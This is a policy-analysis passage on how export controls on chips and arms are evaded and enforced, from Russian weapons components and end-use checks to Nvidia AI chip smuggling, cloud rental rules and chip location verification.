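Criminal cases show how diversion works but not how much of it there is. Chipmakers' export records give a better indication of its scale. For *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), the majority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments for data on exports to Russia and ten other places where firms had reportedly helped Russia obtain chips, including China, Hong Kong, Turkey and Kazakhstan. The four companies' exports to several of these places were "significantly elevated" in 2023 compared with before the war. According to Defense One's *The big loophole allowing Russia to access US chips?* (2024), the staff concluded that the evasion runs largely through China.

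A rise in exports to one of Russia's neighbours can have innocent causes. The country's factories may be growing, or its shops may now import directly what they used to buy through Russia. A rise in US chip sales to Kazakhstan, for example, would be better evidence of diversion if Kazakh exports of the same chips to Russia also rose. That comparison would still miss goods that enter Russia under a false description.

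Weapons recovered in Ukraine provide a second kind of evidence. The Senate staff cite RUSI, a British think tank, which had documented 450 foreign components in Russian weapons by August 2022 and traced 318 of them (about 71 percent) to US companies. Ukraine's corruption-prevention agency later documented 2,797 foreign components, of which 2,007 (about 72 percent) were American. Russian weapons designers evidently rely heavily on US chips, but the counts don't show how many chips arrived after the controls began. A missile fired in mid-2022 probably contained parts bought well before the invasion, and the later count was higher partly because investigators had more wreckage to examine.

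The staff called the chipmakers' efforts to prevent diversion "abjectly lacking". None of the four audited every distributor's export compliance each year, and all except AMD had been slow to answer investigators who found their chips in weapons. Each had blocked sales to suspected diverters since the start of 2024, which the staff took as proof that they could have done so sooner. That inference is plausible, but some of the information that exposed these buyers, such as BIS's supplier lists, dates from 2024.

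The staff compare chipmakers unfavourably with banks, which have to watch for money laundering even though money is harder to tell apart than chips. The comparison is only partly fair, because a bank usually handles money each time it changes hands, while a chipmaker handles a chip only once, when selling it to a distributor, who also handles it only once. Chipmakers can still require distributors to report where the chips go next, and yearly audits would show whether they do. The chipmaker would then know about one more sale, which is enough to catch a distributor that sells to an obvious front company but not to trace a longer chain of resales.

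A second subcommittee report, in December 2024, found that BIS lacked the resources to enforce the controls and had relied too much on the chipmakers, according to ABC News' *US effort to curb China's and Russia's access to advanced computer chips*. Around the same time, the subcommittee's chairman pointed to news stories that Russia's military was still getting Texas Instruments parts through front companies in Hong Kong (Fortune, 2024).

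### What if the goods arrive late and cost more?

The controls probably still made the chips more expensive and slower to get. Russia would presumably have bought them directly if it could, and front companies charge for their services and take time. What the Russian buyers paid and how long they waited can't be worked out from export totals and weapon wreckage, so the size of this effect is much less certain than the fact that chips got through. But it is possible to work out when delays and higher prices would matter.

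Suppose Russian factories need 1,000 chips a month and the new route takes four months longer than the old one. For four months nothing arrives, and then deliveries resume at 1,000 a month. Russia loses 4,000 chips, whether the war lasts one year or five. If the factories had four months of stock, production might not fall at all. A control that permanently stops 10 percent of shipments blocks only 100 chips a month, but after 40 months the total passes 4,000.

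The subcommittee's staff cite reports that the controls constrained Russia at first and became less effective as the war went on. That pattern would result from a one-off delay or from a network gradually learning which sellers and shippers asked few questions, and both probably contributed.

The effect of higher prices depends on what the chips go into. In an invented example, if a $1 million missile contains $10,000 worth of chips, tripling their price adds 2 percent to the cost of the missile. If a $1,000 drone contains $200 worth, tripling their price adds 40 percent. So a mark-up could noticeably reduce the number of cheap drones that a fixed budget buys while hardly affecting missiles. The mark-up also goes to the intermediaries, so when the end user is willing to pay three times the normal price, F can be high enough to attract people whom the risk of prison would otherwise deter.

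### Treating a listed company's subsidiaries as listed

Until 2025, a listed company could often avoid the Entity List's restrictions without hiding anything. BIS applied them to the company's branches in the same country, but not to subsidiaries that were separate legal entities unless they were listed too. The company could therefore set up a subsidiary to place its orders. BIS kept adding subsidiaries to the list, but their owners could keep creating more.

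On September 29, 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties hold a total stake of 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. If one listed company owns 35 percent of Company C and another owns 15 percent, Company C is covered. If Company C owns half of Company D, Company D is covered too, although the two listed companies' combined economic stake in it is only 25 percent. A listed company's 49 percent stake doesn't bring a firm under the rule, but BIS treats a large minority stake as a red flag.

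The rule was in force for only six weeks. BIS suspended it for one year from November 10, 2025, following trade talks between the US and China, according to the Chinese business publication Caixin (2025). Shortly before the year ended, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027, so the rule is still suspended as of December 2026. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that Beijing also extended the suspension of its own controls on 16 US entities for two months, citing the latest round of trade talks. Six weeks is too short to show whether the rule reduced diversion, particularly because BIS had temporarily exempted some transactions.

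The best argument for the rule is that it covers a listed company's new subsidiary from the day it is registered, so BIS doesn't have to discover the subsidiary, hold a vote and publish its name. The Treasury has used the same 50 percent threshold for financial sanctions for years, so many exporters already check ownership. BIS expected the parts of the rule on the Entity List and on military end users to produce only about 205 more licence applications a year. That may mean few lawful sales were at stake, or that exporters would rather turn a customer away than apply for a licence they expect BIS to refuse.

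But checking ownership is much harder than checking names. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% 'Affiliates' Rule Across Entity List* calls the new duties to investigate customers "eye-popping". The government's screening list would no longer name every restricted company, and an exporter could be liable even for an honest mistake. If he knew that a listed party owned part of a customer but couldn't find out how much, he would have to resolve the question, get a licence or qualify for an exception. BIS acknowledges that ownership is opaque in some countries.

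A more basic objection is that the real owner can put the shares in someone else's name. As in a straw purchase of a gun, a nominee, such as a relative, an employee or a hired professional, appears in the company register as the owner while someone else gives the orders. On paper the listed party's stake is zero, and the rule doesn't apply.

Nominees are more practical for some companies than for others, though. The legal owner of a $50 million factory can try to sell it, borrow against it or refuse to give it back, so a listed company would be reckless to hand one to a nominee it didn't trust completely. A trading firm with a rented address and a nearly empty bank account is worth little to a dishonest nominee. An ownership rule should therefore work fairly well against real subsidiaries with buildings, staff and outside lenders, but badly against disposable front companies. It probably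 wouldn't have helped in either of the two cases above. Livshits allegedly set up the New York companies himself, and they were not foreign companies. Nothing in the official account of Eleview suggests that a listed party owned the Turkish, Finnish or Kazakh recipients.

Selling to a listed company's subsidiary still carries some legal risk while the ownership rule is suspended. Carlson and Huneke warned before the rule existed that BIS might see rerouted orders as evidence that the exporter was aware of a high probability of evasion. BIS would have to investigate and prove what the exporter was aware of, whereas under the ownership rule it would need only the share register.

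A newer rule on AI chips doesn't use the list of named buyers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since November 19, 2026, one of the rule's tests has been whether a data centre's customer, or the customer's ultimate parent, is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS doesn't have to name the parent first, but someone still has to identify it, and a nominee can hide an unlisted parent as easily as a listed one.

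## What is an end-use certificate worth, and do checks after delivery help?

An exporter who doesn't know where goods will go after the first sale can still ask for an end-use certificate, a signed promise not to pass them on. If the goods turn up elsewhere, the exporting country knows whom to blame. How well the certificate deters diversion depends on what the signatory would lose by breaking the promise and whether anyone would find out.

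### Who signs

A government normally signs the end-use certificate for arms. Under Switzerland's *Ordinance on War Materiel*, the destination country declares that it will not export, sell, lend or give away the arms without Swiss consent. The Swiss authorities don't require this declaration for individual parts of negligible value. They can reserve the right to inspect the arms on site if they see a raised risk that the arms will reach an undesirable recipient.

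Companies often sign the end-use certificates for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Under the older US rules in *Support documents for license applications*, many applications needed only a statement from the firms buying and receiving the goods. Larger sales to China generally needed a statement from China's commerce ministry, but a company could sign instead for spare parts worth up to $75,000. The exporter kept the ministry's statement on file, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested originals at random. It therefore often ruled on an application without seeing the statement.

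A government that breaks an end-use promise may lose a supplier it needs for spare parts and ammunition, while a front company that breaks the same promise may lose only its name. The loss L in the condition F > p × L + c is therefore usually much larger for a state. But states are harder to punish, because the supplier may care more about the alliance or the next order than about the broken promise.

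### Three ways a certificate can fail

Some certificates are forgeries. In 2002 a UN panel of experts reported that about 200 tonnes of weapons had gone from Belgrade to Liberia, which was then under an arms embargo, on a forged Nigerian certificate. Forgery is the easiest failure to prevent, since the exporting country can ask the supposed issuer whether the document is real. It has to find the issuer's contact details independently, because a forger can also print a false telephone number on the certificate.

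Asking the issuer to confirm a certificate doesn't help if the certificate is genuine but its contents are false. In 1999 Ukraine approved the export of 68 tonnes of arms based on a certificate from Burkina Faso's defence ministry that named Burkina Faso as the final destination. A UN panel on Sierra Leone found that the arms went on to Liberia soon after they landed. In other cases the official who signs may be honest, but the importer has lied to him about who wants the goods.

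A buyer can also make a promise sincerely and break it later. The United Arab Emirates bought Swiss hand grenades and gave them to Jordan, and in 2012 they surfaced in the Syrian civil war, according to The Swiss Times' *India shows Swiss inspectors weapons mainly by video* (2024). If the Emirates had meant to keep the grenades when they signed, even a perfect check at the time of sale would have found nothing wrong.

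Later failures like this one may be the most common kind. *Post-shipment On-site Inspections* (Bromley, Héau and Maletta, 2022) cites an analysis by Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found in war zones. Most of the diversions the group could fully document happened after delivery. Fully documented cases are a selective sample, but they suggest that a better certificate alone would leave much of the problem in place.

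### Visiting the buyer

BIS visits some foreign buyers to see whether the goods are there and in the declared use. Analysts in the United States use export records, licences and intelligence reports to pick shipments, and an export control officer posted abroad makes the visit. A "favourable" rating means the buyer is complying. "Unfavourable" means the officer found signs of diversion or another violation. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, for instance because the firm refused or nobody could find it.

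The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, up from about 1,500 a year in fiscal 2022 and 2023. All but 54 took place after shipment. Officers posted abroad did about 88 percent of the checks. There were 11 of these officers, according to a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, so each would average nearly 150 checks a year, or about three a week.

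The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) has the best figures on results. It covers 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Officers rated 544 favourable, 38 (5.6 percent) unfavourable and 94 (13.9 percent) unverified. Only the unfavourable checks turned up signs of a violation. An unverified check is a useful warning about the firm but doesn't establish that it diverted anything. BIS counted both groups when it told the auditors that almost 20 percent of checks had ended badly and that this demonstrated the checks' effectiveness.

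BIS also picks shipments it considers risky, so neither percentage estimates how much trade is diverted overall. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 shipments look risky, and 10 percent of those and 0.5 percent of the rest reach a barred user. Officers who visit only the risky buyers will find a diversion rate of 10 percent, although the overall rate is under 1.5 percent. If the analysts become worse at spotting risk, the rate officers find will fall even though just as many goods are being diverted.

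The auditors interviewed all eight analysts who worked on these checks and found that they didn't select shipments consistently. One looked at shipments up to 12 months old, and another went back five years. Most gave no sign of using BIS's own guidance on which shipments to pick, and none had carried out a risk assessment. This makes it hard to interpret the rise in the share of unfavourable results from 1 percent in fiscal 2022 to 7 percent in fiscal 2023, which may reflect more diversion or better selection of shipments.

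BIS could learn more by reserving some visits for shipments chosen at random from a defined group, such as exports to one country of the kinds of chips found in Russian missiles. If 300 random visits turned up 15 diverted shipments, the true rate for that group would probably be between 3 and 8 percent. This would use about a sixth of a year's visits, many of them on honest firms, so BIS would miss violations that targeted visits would have caught. But it would have a diversion rate it could compare from year to year.

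Even a favourable rating is limited evidence, because BIS normally notifies the foreign government or the company before a visit, and the officer sees the goods on only one day. A buyer who plans to resell a machine can wait until the officer has left.

### How likely is a visit?

The auditors stress that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exports. The share is far smaller for China and Hong Kong. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts 642 post-shipment checks against 9.3 million exports over five years, or about one in 14,600. BIS objected to this kind of comparison in the Russia audit because most US exports, such as farm goods, fall outside its jurisdiction or pose little risk. The objection is fair, and the share of sensitive shipments that get a visit would be more useful, but neither audit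 gives that figure.

Even a low rate of visits could matter to an intermediary who ships often. If officers visited one in every hundred risky shipments, chosen independently, a front company that handled 50 would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one visit. But it might lose only the $10,000 or so that it cost to set up in the earlier invented example. To deter the people behind it, BIS would have to identify them and link the result of the visit to their next company.

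### What happens after a failed check

A firm that fails a check should go on an internal watch list, which flags it if it appears in a later licence application. BIS can also put a firm it couldn't verify on the public Unverified List, which warns every exporter. The public list is a good tool against front companies because officials can add a firm after trying and failing to confirm that it is legitimate, without having to prove diversion.

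BIS seldom listed companies after unverified checks. Of the 94 such checks in the Russia audit, none of the 29 from fiscal 2022 led to a listing, and only eight of the 65 from fiscal 2023 did. In one case, the company ignored BIS's request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the final recipient was supposed to be. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it. Even adding a party to BIS's internal watch list took 706 days in one case. BIS never added 15 parties to that list, and it added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them.

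The China audit found similar neglect. Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open in BIS's records, and 23 of those had never taken place. Staff had missed the deadline for closing the other 76, half of them by more than a year. Thirteen of these involved Chinese parties that should have been on the watch list but weren't. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reports that managers learned of the backlog from the audit, partly because their software couldn't alert them to overdue checks.

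When officers visit a buyer and find an empty office, the visit does little good if the next exporter never hears about it. BIS could fix much of this without hiring more officers. It accepted both recommendations in the China audit but rejected two of the six in the Russia audit. One was to study the cost of replacing manual searches with automated tools, which BIS called redundant because it was already working on such tools. The other was to work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check, and BIS argued that a fixed number would push staff to rush. Quotas can do that, but as the auditors replied, BIS already sets yearly targets for checks.

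Money is part of the problem. BIS told the auditors that the number of officers and the travel budget limit how many checks it can do. Yet the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that BIS had no long-term plan for the staff it needs, even though its funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024 and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Congress has since provided more money specifically for officers abroad.

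### Did the threat of listing open doors in China?

An officer can't inspect a factory if the host government won't allow it. In October 2022 BIS set deadlines under which a government's refusal would hurt its own companies. If a government blocked a check for 60 days, BIS would move to put the firm on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it could move the firm to the much stricter Entity List.

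The number of checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, which began a week before the announcement. It then fell to 174, still about twice the level of 2020 and 2021. The timing suggests that the threat worked, but China also lifted its pandemic restrictions during fiscal 2023, and BIS was doing more checks elsewhere, with Russia-related checks nearly tripling that year. The figures also count all the checks BIS approved, including the 23 that never happened, so they depend on how many checks BIS planned as well as how many China allowed.

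Better evidence comes from individual firms. In December 2022 BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List after completing checks with the Chinese government's cooperation. At the same time, it moved several Russian firms to the Entity List because the Russian government was still blocking checks. China had a great deal of lawful trade to protect, while Russia had already lost most of its access to sensitive US goods. So the threat of listing probably does change a government's behaviour, but only where its companies still have trade to lose. Even then, the threat only gets inspectors access, and these cases don't show whether less was diverted afterwards.

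### Inspecting arms

The State Department has run a separate programme for commercial arms exports, Blue Lantern, since 1990. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the programme's fiscal 2025 report, the department began more than 390 checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, of which 27 percent were unfavourable. The share was more than one-third the year before. These rates aren't comparable with Commerce's, because Blue Lantern includes checks made before licensing or shipment and treats a refusal to cooperate as unfavourable.

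Refusals were the most common problem, with 55 cases, up from 32 a year earlier. In nine cases officials couldn't confirm that the foreign party existed. The department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag candidates for checks, so this sample is also selected by risk. Some regional rates are based on very few cases. The unfavourable rate in South and Central Asia tripled to 50 percent, but the region accounted for 4 percent of the checks begun, or about 16.

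The State Department can refuse the licence after a bad result, which is a strong sanction if the goods haven't left. It has done less about allied governments that may have misused weapons they already had. The Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations in February 2025, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). State had reported three to Congress since 2019, and for most of the known incidents it couldn't show that it had assessed whether a report was required.

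Ukraine is a more encouraging case. The Intercept (2025) reports that early Pentagon reviews found gaps in the tracking of sensitive weapons, and that later reviews found marked improvement after the US added staff and expanded its monitoring. Ukraine had a strong reason to cooperate because it wanted more weapons. Better tracking also makes diversion easier to notice, but it doesn't necessarily mean that less diversion occurs.

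Switzerland gave itself the right to inspect in November 2012, after the grenades appeared in Syria. By March 2023 it had carried out 54 inspections in 35 countries, about five a year. Germany followed in 2015, after several diversions of German weapons. GRIP (2021), a Belgian research institute, explains that Germany first concentrated on small arms sold outside the EU, NATO and similar countries. Buyers consent to inspections in the end-use certificate, and two German officials then visit at a time and place agreed with the host. Both countries thus choose what to inspect by risk, and neither can inspect unannounced. SIPRI (2021), a peace research institute in Stockholm, counted only eight countries besides the United States that had carried out any inspections.

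A country that has agreed in writing to inspections may still limit them when the inspectors arrive. In November 2023 India let Swiss inspectors handle only a small proportion of the weapons and showed them others by video, but one of the calls failed because of a poor internet connection. Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors* reports that in February 2025 Jordan kept some weapons from the inspectors, who found "no trace" of others. Jordan was also the country that had received the grenades.

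The value of an inspection depends heavily on who chooses the weapons to be inspected. Suppose a country has secretly passed on 10 of its 100 imported rifles. An inspector who asks to see ten rifles, picked at random by serial number, has about a 67 percent chance of naming at least one that is missing. That chance falls to zero if the host chooses the ten, because it can pick them from the 90 it still has.

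Swiss inspections may now become rarer. Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026) reports that on November 29, 2026, 54.3 percent of voters approved a law under which buyers no longer need Swiss consent in every case before passing arms on. Inspectors check whether buyers have kept their promise to get that consent, so they have nothing to check where no promise is required. Keaten's *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (2026) reports that critics feared extremists and lawless states would get Swiss weapons more easily. The government can still demand the promise where security or neutrality requires it. If it keeps demanding it from countries like Jordan, it will lose mainly the inspections that were least likely to find anything.

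### Goods that an inspector can't count

Inspections work best on large objects with serial numbers that stay in one place. Grenades, which prompted the Swiss programme, are harder to check because a government that can't produce them can say its soldiers used them in training. Small electronic parts are harder still, because a distributor will often have sold them before an inspector arrives, leaving only the sales records to check. For the most expensive chips, location checks built into the hardware might replace part of the inspection.

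Guns should be easier to inspect, but BIS has few people where the risk is highest. GAO's *Export Controls* found that in October 2024, no officer's area included 26 of the 36 countries that the US considered most at risk of firearms diversion. BIS mostly relied on agents who flew in for about two weeks at a time, generally between May and September. In 2023 an assassin killed an Ecuadorian presidential candidate with a US-made gun that an exporter had lawfully shipped to Peru.

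In 2024 Commerce stopped relying on checks in those 36 countries. It began refusing licences by default to non-government buyers there and revoked about 1,300 existing ones. A clean record and a respectable appearance were no longer enough to get a gun export licence, whether the buyer was an intermediary or an honest shop. BIS repealed the restrictions in 2025, saying that they had given markets to foreign gun makers without making the US any safer. It went back to relying on case-by-case licensing and inspections, though a year earlier it had no officer in most of those countries.

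## What happened when the controlled goods were AI chips?

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, opened an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei. It contained a die (the piece of silicon that does the computing) made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that produces most of the world's advanced chips to other companies' designs. US rules forbade TSMC to make such chips for Huawei, which had been on the Entity List since 2019. Reuters reported that the die matched one that Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, had ordered. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied having any direct or indirect business with Huawei. The Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

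If the reports are right, Sophgo acted as a straw purchaser. It was not on any list when it placed the order, so it would have passed a name check. The discovery also came late. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later reported that, according to officials, TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and Huawei had all of them.

But TSMC had information that a gun dealer never has. A factory can't make a chip without its full layout, so TSMC could see how large and dense the die was, regardless of who had ordered it.

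### Judging the chip instead of the customer

In January 2025 BIS began to use that information. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that chip factories and the companies that package finished dies must now presume that a logic chip needs a licence for export to any country if it comes from a "16/14 nanometer" production process or a more advanced one. Most of these chips, including those in ordinary phones and laptops, are harmless, so the rule needed exceptions for them.

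WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) lists three ways to overcome the presumption. In the first, a designer approved or authorised by the US government attests that the chip's performance is below the controlled level. In the second, the factory packages the chip itself outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. In the third, an approved packaging company does both. Starting in 2027, the transistor limit is higher for chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need.

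The transistor count is roughly the area of the silicon multiplied by the transistor density of the production process. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a 100 mm² phone chip has about 9 billion, well under the limit, while a 600 mm² AI die has 54 billion and exceeds it. A designer could get under the limit by splitting the AI die into two dies of 27 billion each, so the rule counts the transistors in the whole package and also depends on who assembles it.

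A front company can invent a customer, but the factory that produces a 600 mm² die can tell that it isn't a phone chip. The rule still depends on companies being honest, but those companies are a few large manufacturers and packagers. They have far more to lose than a design firm whose owners can abandon it, so L in the cost condition is much larger.

The approved-designer route still depends on who the customer is. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, an authorised designer can't be located in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. Since April 13, 2026, a designer must also apply for full approval, and it loses its authorised status 180 days after applying. A well-disguised front company could in principle get chips made in those 180 days, though it would have to give the factory information that the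 factory passes on to BIS.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries to which AI chip exports require a licence. A design firm's location and parent company therefore matter more than they did under the original rule, even for chips with few transistors.

Some evidence suggests that Huawei's route to TSMC closed. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that TechInsights had also found TSMC dies in Huawei's newer Ascend 910C processor, but TSMC said they appeared to date from before it cut off Sophgo. Huawei was apparently using up its stock. But TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo months before the rule existed, so the publicity and TSMC's own fear of penalties may be the main reasons the route closed.

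### Shell firms and dummy servers

Sophgo's chip was made to order, and only a handful of factories can make such chips. Nvidia's processors, which most AI companies use, are standard products that pass through server makers, distributors and resellers, and a smuggler needs to find only one of these companies willing to sell.

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a common pattern in four US prosecutions of eleven defendants, filed between November 2025 and October 2026. A front company buys the hardware, the paperwork names a buyer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the shipment on to China. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) counts 14 defendants in five cases, which include guilty pleas but also a ruling that excluded key evidence.

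In the Tampa case, the buyer was Janford Realtor, a company that prosecutors say had never completed a property deal. In Houston, prosecutors say, a warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabelled the goods with an invented brand, SANDKYAN. In a Los Angeles case, shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, and exports to those countries needed no licence at the time. In October 2026 federal agents arrested a California technology executive accused of helping to smuggle servers worth over $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

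The most elaborate allegations concern servers made by Super Micro Computer, a US company. In August 2025, its compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site. Prosecutors say the inspectors were looking at non-working dummies because the real servers had already gone to China. That December, shortly before a Commerce Department inspection, the Taiwanese broker Willy Sun and others allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and swapped them. Sun then answered questions while posing as a law firm's assistant. He has pleaded guilty. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

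Physical inspection clearly caused the alleged smugglers some trouble. But 2,000 dummy servers cost little compared with 2,000 real ones, and the inspectors seem to have relied on casings and stickers, which are easy to copy.

Some of the suspects worked for companies that were expected to check their customers. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The nine included Super Micro employees and a senior Nvidia manager whom prosecutors called the "central figure". China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) describes this as the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China. As with Eleview, better checks on customers would be little help against insiders.

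Long prison sentences may not deter people when the sums are this large. The California executive faces up to 20 years (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). Suppose an intermediary keeps 10 percent of a $300 million trade, or $30 million, and thinks he has a one in four chance of being caught. He would turn the deal down only if he valued the loss from being caught at more than $120 million. Many people would not accept 20 years in prison for any sum of money, but the smuggler needs only a few who would, or who think they won't be caught.

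### How many chips got through?

The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), published in June 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper combined public evidence with a probabilistic model, which represents each uncertain quantity as a range instead of a single number. It estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It also cited China's long record of smuggling US technology and the advantages of Nvidia's chips over those that Chinese firms could buy legally. These arguments make large-scale smuggling plausible but are little help in determining whether the true figure is 50,000 or 300,000.

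The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks on chips, cites a second figure, from the press, of over $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips smuggled in three months of 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips, or 133,000 a year. This is close to the CNAS median, but the agreement may be partly luck, because the two figures cover different years, smuggled chips sell at a mark-up, and the three months may have been unusually busy. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that buyers had another reason to turn to smugglers after April 2025, when the US began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

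The criminal cases suggest that the low end of the CNAS range is too low, at least for 2025. If the 2,107 missing servers held eight chips each, as is usual, one alleged scheme moved nearly 17,000 chips. The cases also suggest how much smuggling goes unpunished. At $30,000 a chip, the $974 million in Faisal's four cases would buy at most about 32,000 chips, less than a quarter of the CNAS median for a single year. The share would be higher using the figures in a CyberScoop opinion piece, which says that prosecutors charged six men within three weeks in spring 2026 with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars.

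Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence" of diversion. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee he did believe computers with Nvidia's chips were being smuggled. There is no longer serious dispute that large-scale smuggling occurs, but there is still disagreement about its size.

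### Renting instead of buying

A barred company may not need to own chips. It can rent time on a data centre in Malaysia and run its programs over the internet, while the chips stay in the country the exporter declared. At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). This was often legal until recently, so not all of it was evasion.

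In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and of whoever really owned the accounts. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and to make sure that their foreign resellers verified customers too. The reseller requirement was important because without it, a US company could verify all its direct customers and still not know who was using its machines.

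Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had made the case for such checks a few months earlier, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They proposed checking only customers above a high threshold of computing power, so ordinary cloud customers would not be affected. They also pointed out that renting out computing power gives a provider more control than selling chips does. An exporter can't recall a chip from Shenzhen, but a cloud company can see how much computing power each customer uses and can cut a customer off at any time. A front company therefore has to keep passing the check for as long as it needs the chips.

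This is a good argument, though it assumes that the cloud company will act on its suspicions even if that means losing a large customer. A barred firm could also spread its work over several providers, so that each saw only a modest account. Commerce hadn't issued a final rule before President Biden left office. President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the reports on AI training, and the proposal appears to have stalled.

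The proposal would also not have covered a Malaysian company that bought its own Nvidia chips and rented them out, because such a company is neither a US cloud company nor a reseller for one. The November 2026 rule covers it by controlling chip exports. An exporter needs a licence to supply a data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence, even if it played no part in the original export.

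Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Companies train leading AI models on tens of thousands of chips. A Chinese firm could try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of 30 unrelated data centres, but training a large model requires the chips to exchange data constantly, and slow links between sites would leave the chips idle much of the time. The rule also adds up the chips in data centres that share work over a network. Splitting the work is much easier when the firm only wants to run finished models, because each site can answer requests on its own.

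Companies that already provide such services have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, so many people might mislabel other work as recommendation systems to qualify. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of how the law applied to earlier rentals "contestable", so disputes over past deals seem likely.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. This closes the route used in the Los Angeles case unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, because sales to such companies in the five countries remain exempt if the exporter reports them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned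 firms in the US leasing or selling advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Janford Realtor was also a US company, from Florida. The exemption spares large US cloud companies a lot of paperwork, but it also gives smugglers more reason to use a company with a US address.

Congress is also considering the Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A reporting channel costs little and could help honest companies, but companies that profit from not asking questions would ignore it.

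Nvidia may have more leverage over chip buyers than the government does, because demand for its chips exceeds supply. It reportedly now asks "neoclouds", newer companies that buy its chips and rent them out, for a list of their customers before it allocates any. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) bases this on a report in The Information, and Nvidia declined to comment. A neocloud caught lying could lose its future supply, which would probably hurt more than a fine, but Nvidia would have to be willing to punish a good customer.

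### Chips that report where they are

Location checks could catch smuggled hardware without an inspector's visit. In the simplest version, a trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back, while the server measures how long this takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, a reply after t milliseconds means that the chip is at most

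d = 300 × t / 2 km

away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the real distance is usually much shorter.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore, and a server there gets its reply in 4 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 600 km of the server. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A smuggler can't speed up the reply, so he can't make a chip in China appear to be in Singapore unless he extracts its key. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is elsewhere, because the network may be congested.

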